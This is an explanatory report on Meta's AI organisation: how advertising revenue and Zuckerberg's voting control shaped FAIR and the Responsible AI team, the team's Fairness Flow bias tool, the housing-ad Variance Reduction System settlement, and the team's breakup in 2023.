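# How Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and redirected its research lab FAIR

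## Meta's AI groups, who pays for them and who controls them

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has run a laboratory for basic AI research, FAIR, since December 2013. For some years it also had a central Responsible AI team (RAI), which studied the harms Meta's own AI systems could do and how to reduce them. Meta dissolved RAI in November 2023. In June 2025 it placed FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and that October it cut the lab's staff. These events raise the question of whether, more generally, a company that depends on advertising revenue will keep paying for AI safety research.

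### How Meta earns its money

Meta's apps are free, and the company sells advertisers access to their users, about 3.58 billion people a day in December 2025. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which $196.18 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertising. Virtual-reality headsets and similar products brought in about 1.1%, and the remaining 1.3% came from a mixed category that the company calls "other revenue."

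Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more per ad on average, so ad revenue rose about 22% (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). AI can increase both. Better recommendations keep people scrolling, so they see more ads, and better targeting makes each ad worth more to the advertiser. A team that improves either can show its value in dollars fairly quickly, which is much harder for a team that publishes basic research or finds reasons to delay a launch.

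The profits from the apps also pay for everything else. In 2025 the apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion, while Reality Labs, the headset division, lost $19.2 billion. Meta's accounts have only those two segments, so they don't list the cost of the AI groups separately. When Meta created MSL, Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, pointed out that an advertising business earning more than $40 billion a quarter could support an AI effort that made no immediate profit. A company that depends on selling AI, or on raising money from investors to build it, has less time to make its AI profitable.

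That room has limits. Alexandr Wang, who leads MSL and previously headed the data-labelling company Scale AI, said on a podcast that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside several times in late 2025. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Li told him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be very bad financially.

There is some dispute over what Meta wants from AI in return. Fortune (August 2025) described the company's push for speed more as an extension of its "product machine" than as an attempt to solve humanity's great problems. According to Barchart, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, gave shareholders a broader list of aims in May 2026: better apps and advertising, personal AI agents, agents for businesses, and AI hardware. Some of these could one day earn money without ads, but the 2025 accounts show little sign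 of that yet.

### Who controls the company

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of them. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, this gave him 60.8% of all votes on 1 April 2026. He has about 3.4 billion votes and all other shareholders together have about 2.2 billion, although he owns only 13% or 14% of the company's stock.

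At Meta's 2025 annual meeting, the investor NorthStar Asset Management proposed giving every share one vote. NorthStar put support among outside shareholders at 88%, but that was only about a third of the total vote. Its proposal was on the ballot again in May 2026, along with one asking for a yearly report on the risks of improper data use in Meta's AI. Shareholders voted down the outside proposals, Barchart reported.

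Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying that it lets management think about the long term. That argument has some merit for basic research, which takes years to produce results. A founder whom investors cannot remove can fund research through bad quarters, but he can also drop it when he loses interest. The chief executive of an ordinary company could also close a research team without asking shareholders, but would risk an investor revolt that Zuckerberg does not face. Eleven of the twelve directors on Meta's 2026 ballot count as independent under stock exchange rules, and a committee of independent directors oversees generative AI as part of product compliance, but Zuckerberg has most of the votes that elect them.

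Advertising money or Mark Zuckerberg's judgement could explain almost anything Meta does to a research team, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using Meta's record alone.

### The groups

**FAIR** originally stood for Facebook AI Research and now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Zuckerberg founded it with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and its mission statement promised "open research for the benefit of all". In *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), a former researcher who left in 2021 recalled that researchers could pitch a project to their manager and just do it. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research there in 2019, compared the work to a professor's, with more computing power and better pay. Success also seems to have meant roughly what it means to a professor, which is producing results that other researchers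 take up. Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs in 2022, into one group with its generative AI staff in 2024, and into MSL in 2025.

**RAI** was a central team, a separate group with its own head and budget that did safety work for the whole company. The alternative is embedding, where safety staff sit inside product teams and answer to product managers. Part of RAI grew out of the Society and AI Lab (SAIL), which five people started in April 2018. RAI's success was harder to measure than FAIR's, because the figures include the delays caused by safety work but not the harms those delays prevent.

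**The GenAI group** was a product organisation that Meta formed in February 2023. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president, ran it. FAIR built the first two versions of Llama, Meta's family of large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The GenAI group then took over Llama and released Llama 4 in April 2025. The group's success depended on whether its models could keep up with competitors' and whether Meta could build products on them.

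**MSL** has held all of Meta's main AI teams since 30 June 2025, when Zuckerberg announced the division in an internal memo. Wang became chief AI officer and split the division into four parts that August. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists them as TBD Lab, FAIR, a team for products and applied research, and a team for infrastructure such as data centres. Most of Meta's senior AI leaders now report to Wang, according to The American Bazaar. MSL's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, according to the wiki article *Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

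**TBD Lab** (short for "to be determined") is the small team inside MSL that trains Meta's largest models. Wang heads it himself. Its stated goal is superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In the short term, its measure of success is the next model, which Li was so worried about.

Fortune noted in June 2025, when news of the new lab broke, that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. Yet Wang's August memo made FAIR "an innovation engine for MSL", whose ideas would go into TBD Lab's training runs. The quotation comes from The Verge's article *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, which also reports that Wang moved a team called "Trust" into the products group. If that team handled the safety of Meta's AI assistant, as its name suggests, the move embedded safety work in a product group.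 None of the four parts of MSL was a central safety team.

### Three kinds of safety-relevant research

"AI safety research" is too broad a label for these cases because at Meta it can mean at least three things, which have had different fates.

One is reducing the harms of products that people already use. RAI existed to do this, though it was never the only group that contributed. For example, Goldman credits FAIR's research with helping Meta find extremism and hate speech on its platforms. The work requires access to live systems and their data, and enough standing in the company to make a product manager change something.

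Another is open research that outsiders can use to study AI, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Meta published the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so that anyone could download it, run it and examine its inner workings, which a chat window doesn't allow. Open weights have mixed effects on safety because they also let people remove a model's safeguards, but a good deal of independent research depends on them. Open research requires computing power and permission to publish. Meta has not given it up altogether, and launched a new family of open models in September 2026, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

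The remaining kind is testing and aligning the most capable models. Testers try to find out, preferably before release, whether a model could help someone mount a serious attack or might deceive the people who run it. Alignment means trying to train a model to behave as its developers intend. At Meta, this work includes the safety work it rebuilt in 2026 for its newest models. Meta also takes part in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of such systems. This kind of work mainly requires access to models that nobody outside the company has seen, which in practice means working closely with the people who train them.

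These kinds of work require many of the same skills but different access, so a team can be strong in one and absent from another. FAIR could release Llama 2 publicly without having any say over what Instagram recommends to teenagers. TBD Lab could test a model thoroughly without publishing anything that outside researchers can use. The end of RAI in 2023 is therefore evidence mainly about Meta's work on product harms. It is little evidence of whether Meta would test a powerful model three years later, and good testing in 2026 would not make up for a loss of open research.

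### Main events, 2013 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Zuckerberg and LeCun found FAIR |
| April 2018 | Five people start SAIL, later part of RAI |
| 2022 | Meta moves FAIR into Reality Labs |
| February 2023 | FAIR releases Llama; Meta forms the GenAI group |
| November 2023 | Meta dissolves RAI |
| January 2024 | Meta combines FAIR and the GenAI group |
| June 2025 | Zuckerberg creates MSL |
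| August 2025 | Wang divides MSL into four teams |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR |
| November 2025 | LeCun leaves the post of chief AI scientist |
| April 2026 | MSL releases Muse Spark |
| September 2026 | Meta launches the Muse agent and new open models |

### How good the evidence is

The revenue and voting figures come from Meta's own financial reporting, which is among the most reliable kinds of information about a company. Most of what outsiders know about the research teams comes from less reliable sources.

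Much of the evidence comes from leaked memos. These are good evidence of who reports to whom but poorer evidence of why, since executives write them to win their staff's support. Repeated coverage can also make the memos look better confirmed than they are. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* relied on Bloomberg for its account of the August 2025 split, and The American Bazaar relied on Business Insider. All of these outlets were describing Wang's announcement to his own staff, so they amount to one source.

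Most of the criticism comes from former employees. Goldman spoke to seven of them in April 2025, some of whom asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to talk about Meta. FAIR had about 1,000 staff at the time, according to the Financial Times, and people who have left a lab may well think worse of it than people who stayed. The former employees also did not all agree. Falcon called the turn towards products a "natural evolution", and Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team lost its jobs in 2022, thought it would be great if FAIR disappeared. But several former staff independently described the same decline, and the later job cuts make their account easier to believe.

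Meta sometimes confirms basic facts but tends to say less when its answer would settle a dispute. A spokesperson confirmed the report of about 600 job cuts, Emma Roth wrote in The Verge. Former staff told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, and Meta answered that it does not comment on how it allocates computing. When Meta parted with Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, in October 2026, a Meta spokesperson said only that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

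The biggest gap in the public evidence is how much Meta spends on safety. Meta publishes no safety budget, and it reported its $57.4 billion of research and development spending for 2025 as a single line covering everything from ad targeting to headsets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta spends more on safety now than it did when RAI existed. The case has to rest on cruder evidence: how many people a team had, whom they answered to, and what they could publish or change.

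## What the Responsible AI team was allowed to work on, 2018 to 2022

In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. This set off the worst publicity crisis in the history of the company, which was called Facebook until it became Meta in October 2021. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero founded the team, SAIL, that April, and in 2020 it merged with a data privacy group to form RAI.

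The fullest account of these years is Karen Hao's (2021) investigation for MIT Technology Review, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*. Hao interviewed Quiñonero repeatedly, with a Facebook press officer on the calls, and spoke to executives and to current and former employees, many of them anonymous. She concluded that the team's work, whatever it did about discrimination, was essentially irrelevant to misinformation, extremism and political polarization.

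### Five people and a broad brief

Quiñonero knew the systems he was supposed to make less harmful. He had built some of Facebook's first ad-targeting models and then FBLearner Flow, a platform that let engineers with little AI experience train and launch models within days. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it.

He could choose almost any problem involving AI and society. One early proposal for addressing polarization was to have software find comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default, though readers could still click to see them. SAIL's members also planned to write guidelines for product teams. They hoped SAIL would eventually become the company's hub for evaluating AI projects, with the power to stop those that broke the guidelines.

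SAIL never got that power. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to win support or money for work that didn't directly help Facebook grow, and some of SAIL's ideas would have slowed growth. The team received few resources, and many of its ideas "stayed largely academic."

### The turn to AI bias

In late August 2018, as the US midterm elections approached, President Trump accused Facebook, Google and Twitter of bias against conservatives, and the hashtag #StopTheBias spread. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias, in which models treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to remove it from content-moderation models. By the end of the meeting, AI bias was Quiñonero's top priority, and he had more money and a bigger team. Rachad Alao, who became RAI's engineering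 director, said the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work.

Hao thinks the motive was growth, because angry conservatives might leave Facebook and a Republican government might regulate it. Schroepfer also expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. Facebook denied that growth or the prospect of new laws was the reason. A spokesperson said the company set up the team because it was "the right thing to do".

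That answer explains why the team existed, while Hao's claim was mainly about why its focus narrowed. The timing supports her claim, since Zuckerberg had gone five months without meeting the head of SAIL, but it doesn't prove what he was thinking. Bias was also a real problem, as Facebook was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for it. Quiñonero may have sincerely wanted to fix that, even if he got his budget because the work was politically useful.

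### Why ranking stayed out of reach

Many of SAIL's original worries involved ranking, which is how models decide which posts, groups and ads each person sees. Drawing on Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, Hao described how engineers launched a new ranking model. They trained it on FBLearner Flow, tested it on a small share of users and measured the change in likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, they discarded the model. Otherwise they launched it and kept monitoring it. Every few days, Gade's engineers got an alert that some measure of engagement had dropped, and they had to work out why.

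A model that showed people less inflammatory material would tend to fail this test, which counted the lost engagement but not the harm avoided. In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules.

Zuckerberg's remedy was to train other models to recognise "borderline" posts and push them down the feed. Hao objected that such models need thousands or even millions of examples before they can recognise a new kind of falsehood, and that the ranking models keep promoting it in the meantime.

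Facebook's staff had considered changing the ranking itself. In 2017 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force on polarization, which found that reducing polarization would lower engagement. The task force suggested, for example, that Facebook recommend a more diverse range of groups, and conceded that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Facebook did not go ahead with most of them, and the task force disbanded. A former AI researcher told Hao that his team had also proposed changing the ranking for users who showed possible signs of depression, so that they would see gloomy material less often. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of that proposal.

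RAI never had a mandate to work on recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. Hao attributed this to Zuckerberg's fear of alienating conservatives, which she said Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, shared. A Facebook spokesperson said instead that the teams with the relevant expertise each handled their own part of the platform. Quiñonero said RAI could not feasibly study everything itself.

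He had a point, because the team had only about 30 people in 2020 and later nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarised reporting by Business Insider. But when Hao reviewed Facebook's full list of its other work on misinformation, hate speech and polarization, she found no team with that mandate either. Schroepfer had also told her that the company's "best practice" was to have a dedicated central team for important problems that were not yet well defined, and this problem surely fit that description.

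### How Fairness Flow worked

Isabel Kloumann, one of SAIL's five founders, had brought with her an early version of a tool for measuring bias in AI models. The team built it into Fairness Flow, its main technical product. According to Meta's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), a test went roughly like this:

1. An engineer supplied the model's predictions, the correct answers (called labels), the group each example belonged to, such as an age band or gender, and weights to correct for uneven sampling.
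2. The tool split the data by group and counted the examples in each, since a model often does badly on groups that are rare in its data.
3. It calculated how accurate the model was for each group, and whether it systematically over- or underestimated the outcome for any of them.
4. It reported the differences and how statistically reliable they were. It could also store the results so that engineers could monitor the model over time.
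5. The product team looked for the cause of any gap and decided whether it was unfair and what to change.

The labels could also be biased, because they often came from people, so Fairness Flow compared ordinary labellers' decisions with experts' decisions too. In an invented example, labellers looking for bullying wrongly mark 10% of group A's harmless posts and miss 20% of its bullying. For group B, they wrongly mark 20% and miss 10%. Are group B's posts harder to judge, or are the labellers stricter with them?

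The tool used signal detection theory for this, a method from psychology that treats each decision as a comparison between a noisy impression and a cut-off. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook staff including Quiñonero and Kloumann, gave the formulas. The cut-off is Φ⁻¹(1 − false alarm rate), and the labellers' ability to tell the two kinds of post apart is the cut-off minus Φ⁻¹(miss rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. In the invented case, the ability is about 2.1 for both groups, but the cut-off is 1.28 for group A and 0.84 for group B. This means the labellers can judge both groups equally well but are harder on group B.

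This was careful work, but product teams didn't have to use it. Meta called Fairness Flow "optional, though it is encouraged" and said it hoped to require full fairness assessments eventually. Instagram went furthest. It planned to have a document called a model card, which would include a bias assessment, for every one of its models by the end of 2022. Hao found that none of the teams running the news feed, the ad service or other products had to test for fairness, and that their pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth.

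Making the tool compulsory would not have solved everything, because a system that recommended extremist groups to everyone could easily pass a test comparing its results for different groups of people. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies' effects on human rights, asked Hao whether recommending such groups to everyone would make Facebook fair. Bakalar and colleagues distinguished between whether a system works equally well for different groups and whether the product's goals are fair. They wrote that fixing the goals might take "significant reallocation of resources by product leadership", which RAI could recommend but not order.

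### Two definitions of a fair misinformation detector

The team's guidance on fairness also conflicted with how Kaplan's policy staff used the word. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why this mattered.

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts in a week, and 600 of group A's and 200 of group B's are false. A detector catches 80% of the false posts in each group and never flags an accurate one. It flags 480 posts from group A and 160 from group B, and misses 160 false posts in total.

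The detector flags three times as many of group A's posts because group A published three times as many false ones. This is fair by one definition, since a false post has the same chance of being caught whoever wrote it.

Under the other definition, a fair detector flags both groups equally, so this one is biased against group A. Engineers could fix that by cutting group A's flags to 160, but the detector would then miss 440 of group A's false posts and 40 of group B's, three times as many in total as before. They could instead raise group B's flags to 480, but group B published only 200 false posts, so the detector would flag at least 280 accurate ones.

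RAI supported the first definition in its guidance for Fairness Flow. It advised that if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, a model should flag more of their content, and likewise for liberals. Bakalar and colleagues gave the theory behind this. If missing a bad post is *c* times as harmful as wrongly removing a good one, total harm is lowest when the system removes every post whose probability of being bad is above 1/(1 + *c*). In their spam example, a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, so *c* is 0.1 and the system should remove posts that are at least 91% likely to be spam. The formula does not include how much spam a group posts, so the same cut-off applies to everyone as long as mistakes are equally harmful for everyone, and a group that posts more spam will usually lose more posts.

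According to Hao, members of Kaplan's team enforced the second definition. They took fairness to mean that a misinformation model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and when a model did, they stopped its launch and demanded changes. A former researcher whose work went through these reviews said team members once blocked a medical misinformation detector because of such a gap. The detector had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher said a version that met the demand would have had "literally no impact on the actual problem".

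A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that this was a pattern. He said the cases in the press were "all individual instances" that reporters had mischaracterised, and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. MIT Technology Review corrected the article to clarify that Kaplan himself had not used Fairness Flow. The story of the medical detector comes from one anonymous person, though Hao also cited reports in the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times of policy executives weakening other projects on similar grounds.

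The policy staff's suspicion has some merit. If the people who label posts as false are harder on conservatives, a model trained on their labels will be too, and it will still look fair under the first definition. But the sensible response is to check the labels for bias, which Fairness Flow could do. Forcing the totals to match hides any bias in the labels and, if there is none, makes the model unfair.

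### What the team published

The team produced more than 20 system cards, public descriptions of how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram. Benzinga reported that some insiders were unhappy with how long the cards took, and that the team faced "competing interests" and had to compete for resources. The cards covered recommendation systems that RAI had no mandate to change. They could help a user or a regulator understand why a post appeared, and Meta could publish them without accepting lower engagement.

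### The housing-ad settlement

The strictest fairness rules Meta faced in this period applied to Facebook's ads. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled at once. It denied wrongdoing but paid a $115,054 penalty, the highest the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to build a new system for delivering housing ads, and a court would oversee its compliance until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

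Whether RAI helped build that system is unconfirmed. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by Meta's vice president of civil rights, Roy Austin, described a year of work with the Justice Department and mentioned Meta's "responsible AI principles", but did not credit the team. The most likely link is Fairness Flow, which Meta had started using to study errors in its ads system by March 2021. This makes it plausible that RAI contributed, but doesn't prove it.

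The problem was that an ad could reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser targeted everyone. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that ads compete in an auction for each chance to appear on someone's screen. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a quality score. If Meta's models predict that white users are more likely to click on an ad for a flat, white users will see it more often.

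Meta's answer was the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the VRS works out each group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times it has appeared on a screen. It compares that with the group's share of all ad impressions in the eligible audience, the people the advertiser was trying to reach, over the previous 30 days. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

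Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring each group's share of impressions closer to its share of the eligible audience.

The settlement required a set percentage of housing ads to stay within a variance of 10%, and a smaller percentage to stay within 5%. The targets rose during 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table gives its figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, taken from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

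| Share of housing ads within the limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% limit | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% limit | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% limit | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% limit | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all five audits that covered this period. With the Justice Department's consent, Meta proposed and paid the auditor, Guidehouse, and it supplied the totals that Guidehouse worked from. This dependence on Meta is a less serious weakness because Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside the company. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads, half to measure variance by race and half by gender, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the VRS on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without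 the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

But the VRS ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons that Imana and colleagues examined by group, both groups saw less of the ad. The researchers also tested a different method, which split the ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than the VRS did, and at lower cost, so the loss of reach came from Meta's design.

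The targets have loopholes. They count impressions, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. The 10% target for race allows a company to leave out 19% of its ads. Using a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this.

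### Where the law applied

RAI's kind of work may have succeeded mainly where the law required it. The best evidence comes from 2023, when Meta extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran an ad for a hair product, which they expected Meta's models to show mostly to Black women, and labelled it as a housing, job or credit ad. The audience was 43–44% Black under the housing label. Under the job and credit labels it was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% without the VRS, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads.

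This is close to a controlled experiment, because the company and the technology were the same and the main known difference was the legal duty, but it covers only one ad and three audiences. The result fits the rest of the team's record. Fairness Flow stayed optional, and the polarization proposals, which no law required, were mostly not adopted. Jérôme Pesenti, a former vice president of AI at Meta, told Business Insider that RAI began to shift towards legal compliance in 2022, which he thought was reasonable. An unnamed insider described the new job as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again", according to Benzinga.

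No law required Facebook to fund work on AI bias in September 2018. Political pressure seems to have been enough. The size of the penalty doesn't explain why the housing system worked either, since Meta earns $115,054 in about 18 seconds at its 2025 rate of revenue. Unlike Fairness Flow, the settlement had numerical targets, regular audits and a judge who could enforce them.

It covered only housing ads and did not change the ranking of ordinary posts, which had worried SAIL in 2018. In a broader settlement four years later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and overhaul Facebook and Instagram over claims that the platforms had harmed and addicted children (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*).

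## How the Responsible AI team was broken up, 2022 to 2023

In June 2022, the month it settled the housing case, Meta also broke up the division that RAI belonged to, though RAI itself lasted another 17 months. RAI, FAIR and the teams that put AI into Meta's products had all reported to Jérôme Pesenti. Meta (2022) announced on 2 June, in a post by its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, that Pesenti was leaving and that his teams would move to other parts of the company.

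### A new home in Social Impact

Bosworth wrote that the plan was Pesenti's. He said a central AI division had helped in some ways, but its work often didn't make it into products because "the last mile proves to be too far". The product groups would now own their AI systems, on condition that they also kept advancing the technology. Axios, in *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022), also reported that Pesenti helped design the new structure. Benzinga, summarising Business Insider, gave a different but possibly compatible account, in which Bosworth had the larger role and arranged RAI's move after he succeeded Schroepfer as technology chief.

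The plan was meant to bring AI teams closer to the products, and it did for most of them. The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and protecting users joined Meta's product engineers. RAI went to Social Impact, which made tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. This separated RAI from the people who built the ranking and ad models that its tools could test. Bosworth also set up a group of AI leaders under Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's heads, to judge AI progress across Meta. He did not mention making it responsible for safety.

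RAI had also lost its senior backers. Quiñonero had left in 2021, Schroepfer was no longer technology chief, and Pesenti was now leaving. Losing them probably mattered more for RAI than it would have for an advertising team, which could point to the revenue it brought in.

### The Responsible Innovation team

Three months later, Meta closed a separate team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, which considered the possible harms of any new product, whether or not it used AI. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the team in 2018, and it had around two dozen staff, including engineers and ethics experts, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

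In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared her team to a family doctor who looks at the whole patient and calls in specialists. A product team would come to it early, perhaps through office hours or a workshop, and together they worked out which of ten areas the product might affect, such as privacy, well-being or fairness. Stewart's team then brought in relevant specialists, including people who worked on responsible uses of AI, and sometimes outside experts or members of communities the product could hurt. Her team advised Facebook Dating not to include a race filter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*.

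Stewart described a service that product teams sought out. She did not mention any power to hold up a launch, and she said that separate privacy and safety teams reviewed products before release.

Meta told the Journal in September 2022 that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most of the staff would get other roles, but it did not guarantee everyone a job. Taylor noted that in July the company had reported its first fall in revenue since its stock market listing, that its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and that Zuckerberg had said teams were "going to shrink". Cutting two dozen salaries would save little for a company that was putting $10 billion into the metaverse, though the same is true of almost any single team.

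The closure probably hurt RAI as well, because Stewart's team had been one way for product teams to find AI specialists while a design was still easy to change.

### Layoffs and headcounts

RAI shrank from a peak of nearly 40 people to an estimated 25 by 2023, according to Business Insider figures that Benzinga summarised. Meta laid off some of the team's members earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Meta called 2023, a year of cuts, its "year of efficiency".

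These figures warrant some caution because they all come from one news report, which Benzinga summarized partly with AI tools. They also do not separate people who lost their jobs from people who resigned or moved elsewhere in Meta.

Accounts also differ on when the team began. Benzinga dates it to 2020, while *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that Quiñonero took charge of it in 2018. The disagreement is mostly about names, since the 2020 date is for RAI and the 2018 date is for SAIL. The team grew almost eightfold from SAIL's five founders before it shrank, but measured from 2020, when it had 30 people, it grew by less than a third and ended up smaller than it started. The 2020 comparison is fairer because some of the earlier growth came from absorbing the data privacy group.

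### The turn to legal compliance

The people who remained had a narrower job. RAI's shift towards compliance had begun under Esteban Arcaute, its technical engineering lead. Pesenti called the shift reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it.

There was a good case for the shift. The housing settlement had shown what legal pressure could achieve, and more regulation seemed to be coming. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that Meta might expect complying with the law to become more urgent than getting advice from its own ethicists within a year.

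Compliance work still left out problems that no law covered, including most of what SAIL had set out to study. It also made RAI easier to break up, because a company that already has lawyers to explain what the law requires and engineers to carry it out has less need of a separate research team for compliance.

David Evan Harris worked on Meta's Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams between 2018 and 2023. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI legislation was "urgently needed" to provide guardrails.

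### What Meta told two governments in October 2023

Meta was still presenting RAI as a reason to trust the company a month before the breakup. Meta (2023) wrote in its 20 October 2023 response to the UK AI Safety Summit that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which supported work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

Five days later, Meta (2023) replied to questions from the US senator Edward Markey about its new chatbots and young people. Markey had asked whether and how Meta had tested the chatbots for discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics, which was RAI's speciality. Kevin Martin, Meta's vice president for North America policy, cited the safety training of Llama 2, filters for harmful answers, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He added that Meta was "taking steps to help reduce potential bias", but he did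 not name a test for discrimination or mention RAI or Fairness Flow. RAI may still have helped, though the reply was an obvious place to say so.

### The breakup

On 18 November 2023, the technology news site The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was breaking up RAI. Most of the staff would join the GenAI group, according to Reuters. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reported that the others would go to the unit that ran Meta's AI infrastructure.

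Meta confirmed the move the same day. It said the staff would keep working to prevent harms from AI, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesperson, said those in the GenAI group would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, and that the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

Meta's statement to the UK summit was therefore out of date within 29 days. The policy staff who wrote it may not have known about the plan, or Meta may count moving safety staff into a product group as investing in them. Meta had not promised to keep the team, but an official who relied on the statement to understand how Meta organised its safety work would have been wrong by the end of November.

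Anyone at Meta who wanted safety staff near its newest risks had good reason to put them in the GenAI group. This is a better explanation for the move than saving money, which is less convincing here than it was for the earlier cuts because Meta was presumably still paying these people. Most of the safety work Meta described in its response to the UK summit concerned Llama 2 and the new chatbots. Employees, contractors and outside firms had tested whether Llama 2 would help with crimes, give bad medical advice or violate privacy. Meta had also submitted it to a public event in Las Vegas that August, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies.

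But RAI had mostly worked on older systems. Meta had published 22 system cards before it added two for generative AI that autumn. The chatbots were still being tested only in the United States, while the ranking models determined what billions of people saw. Embedding RAI's fairness specialists in the news feed team would have brought them closer to the systems they knew. Meta instead moved most of them to a different product. The only part of its public explanation that covers the older systems is Carvill's promise of support across the company.

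### The case for embedding

Embedded staff can hear about a product while it is still being planned, and they learn what its engineers can realistically change. Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethics and engineering teams both gain from understanding each other's goals and constraints.

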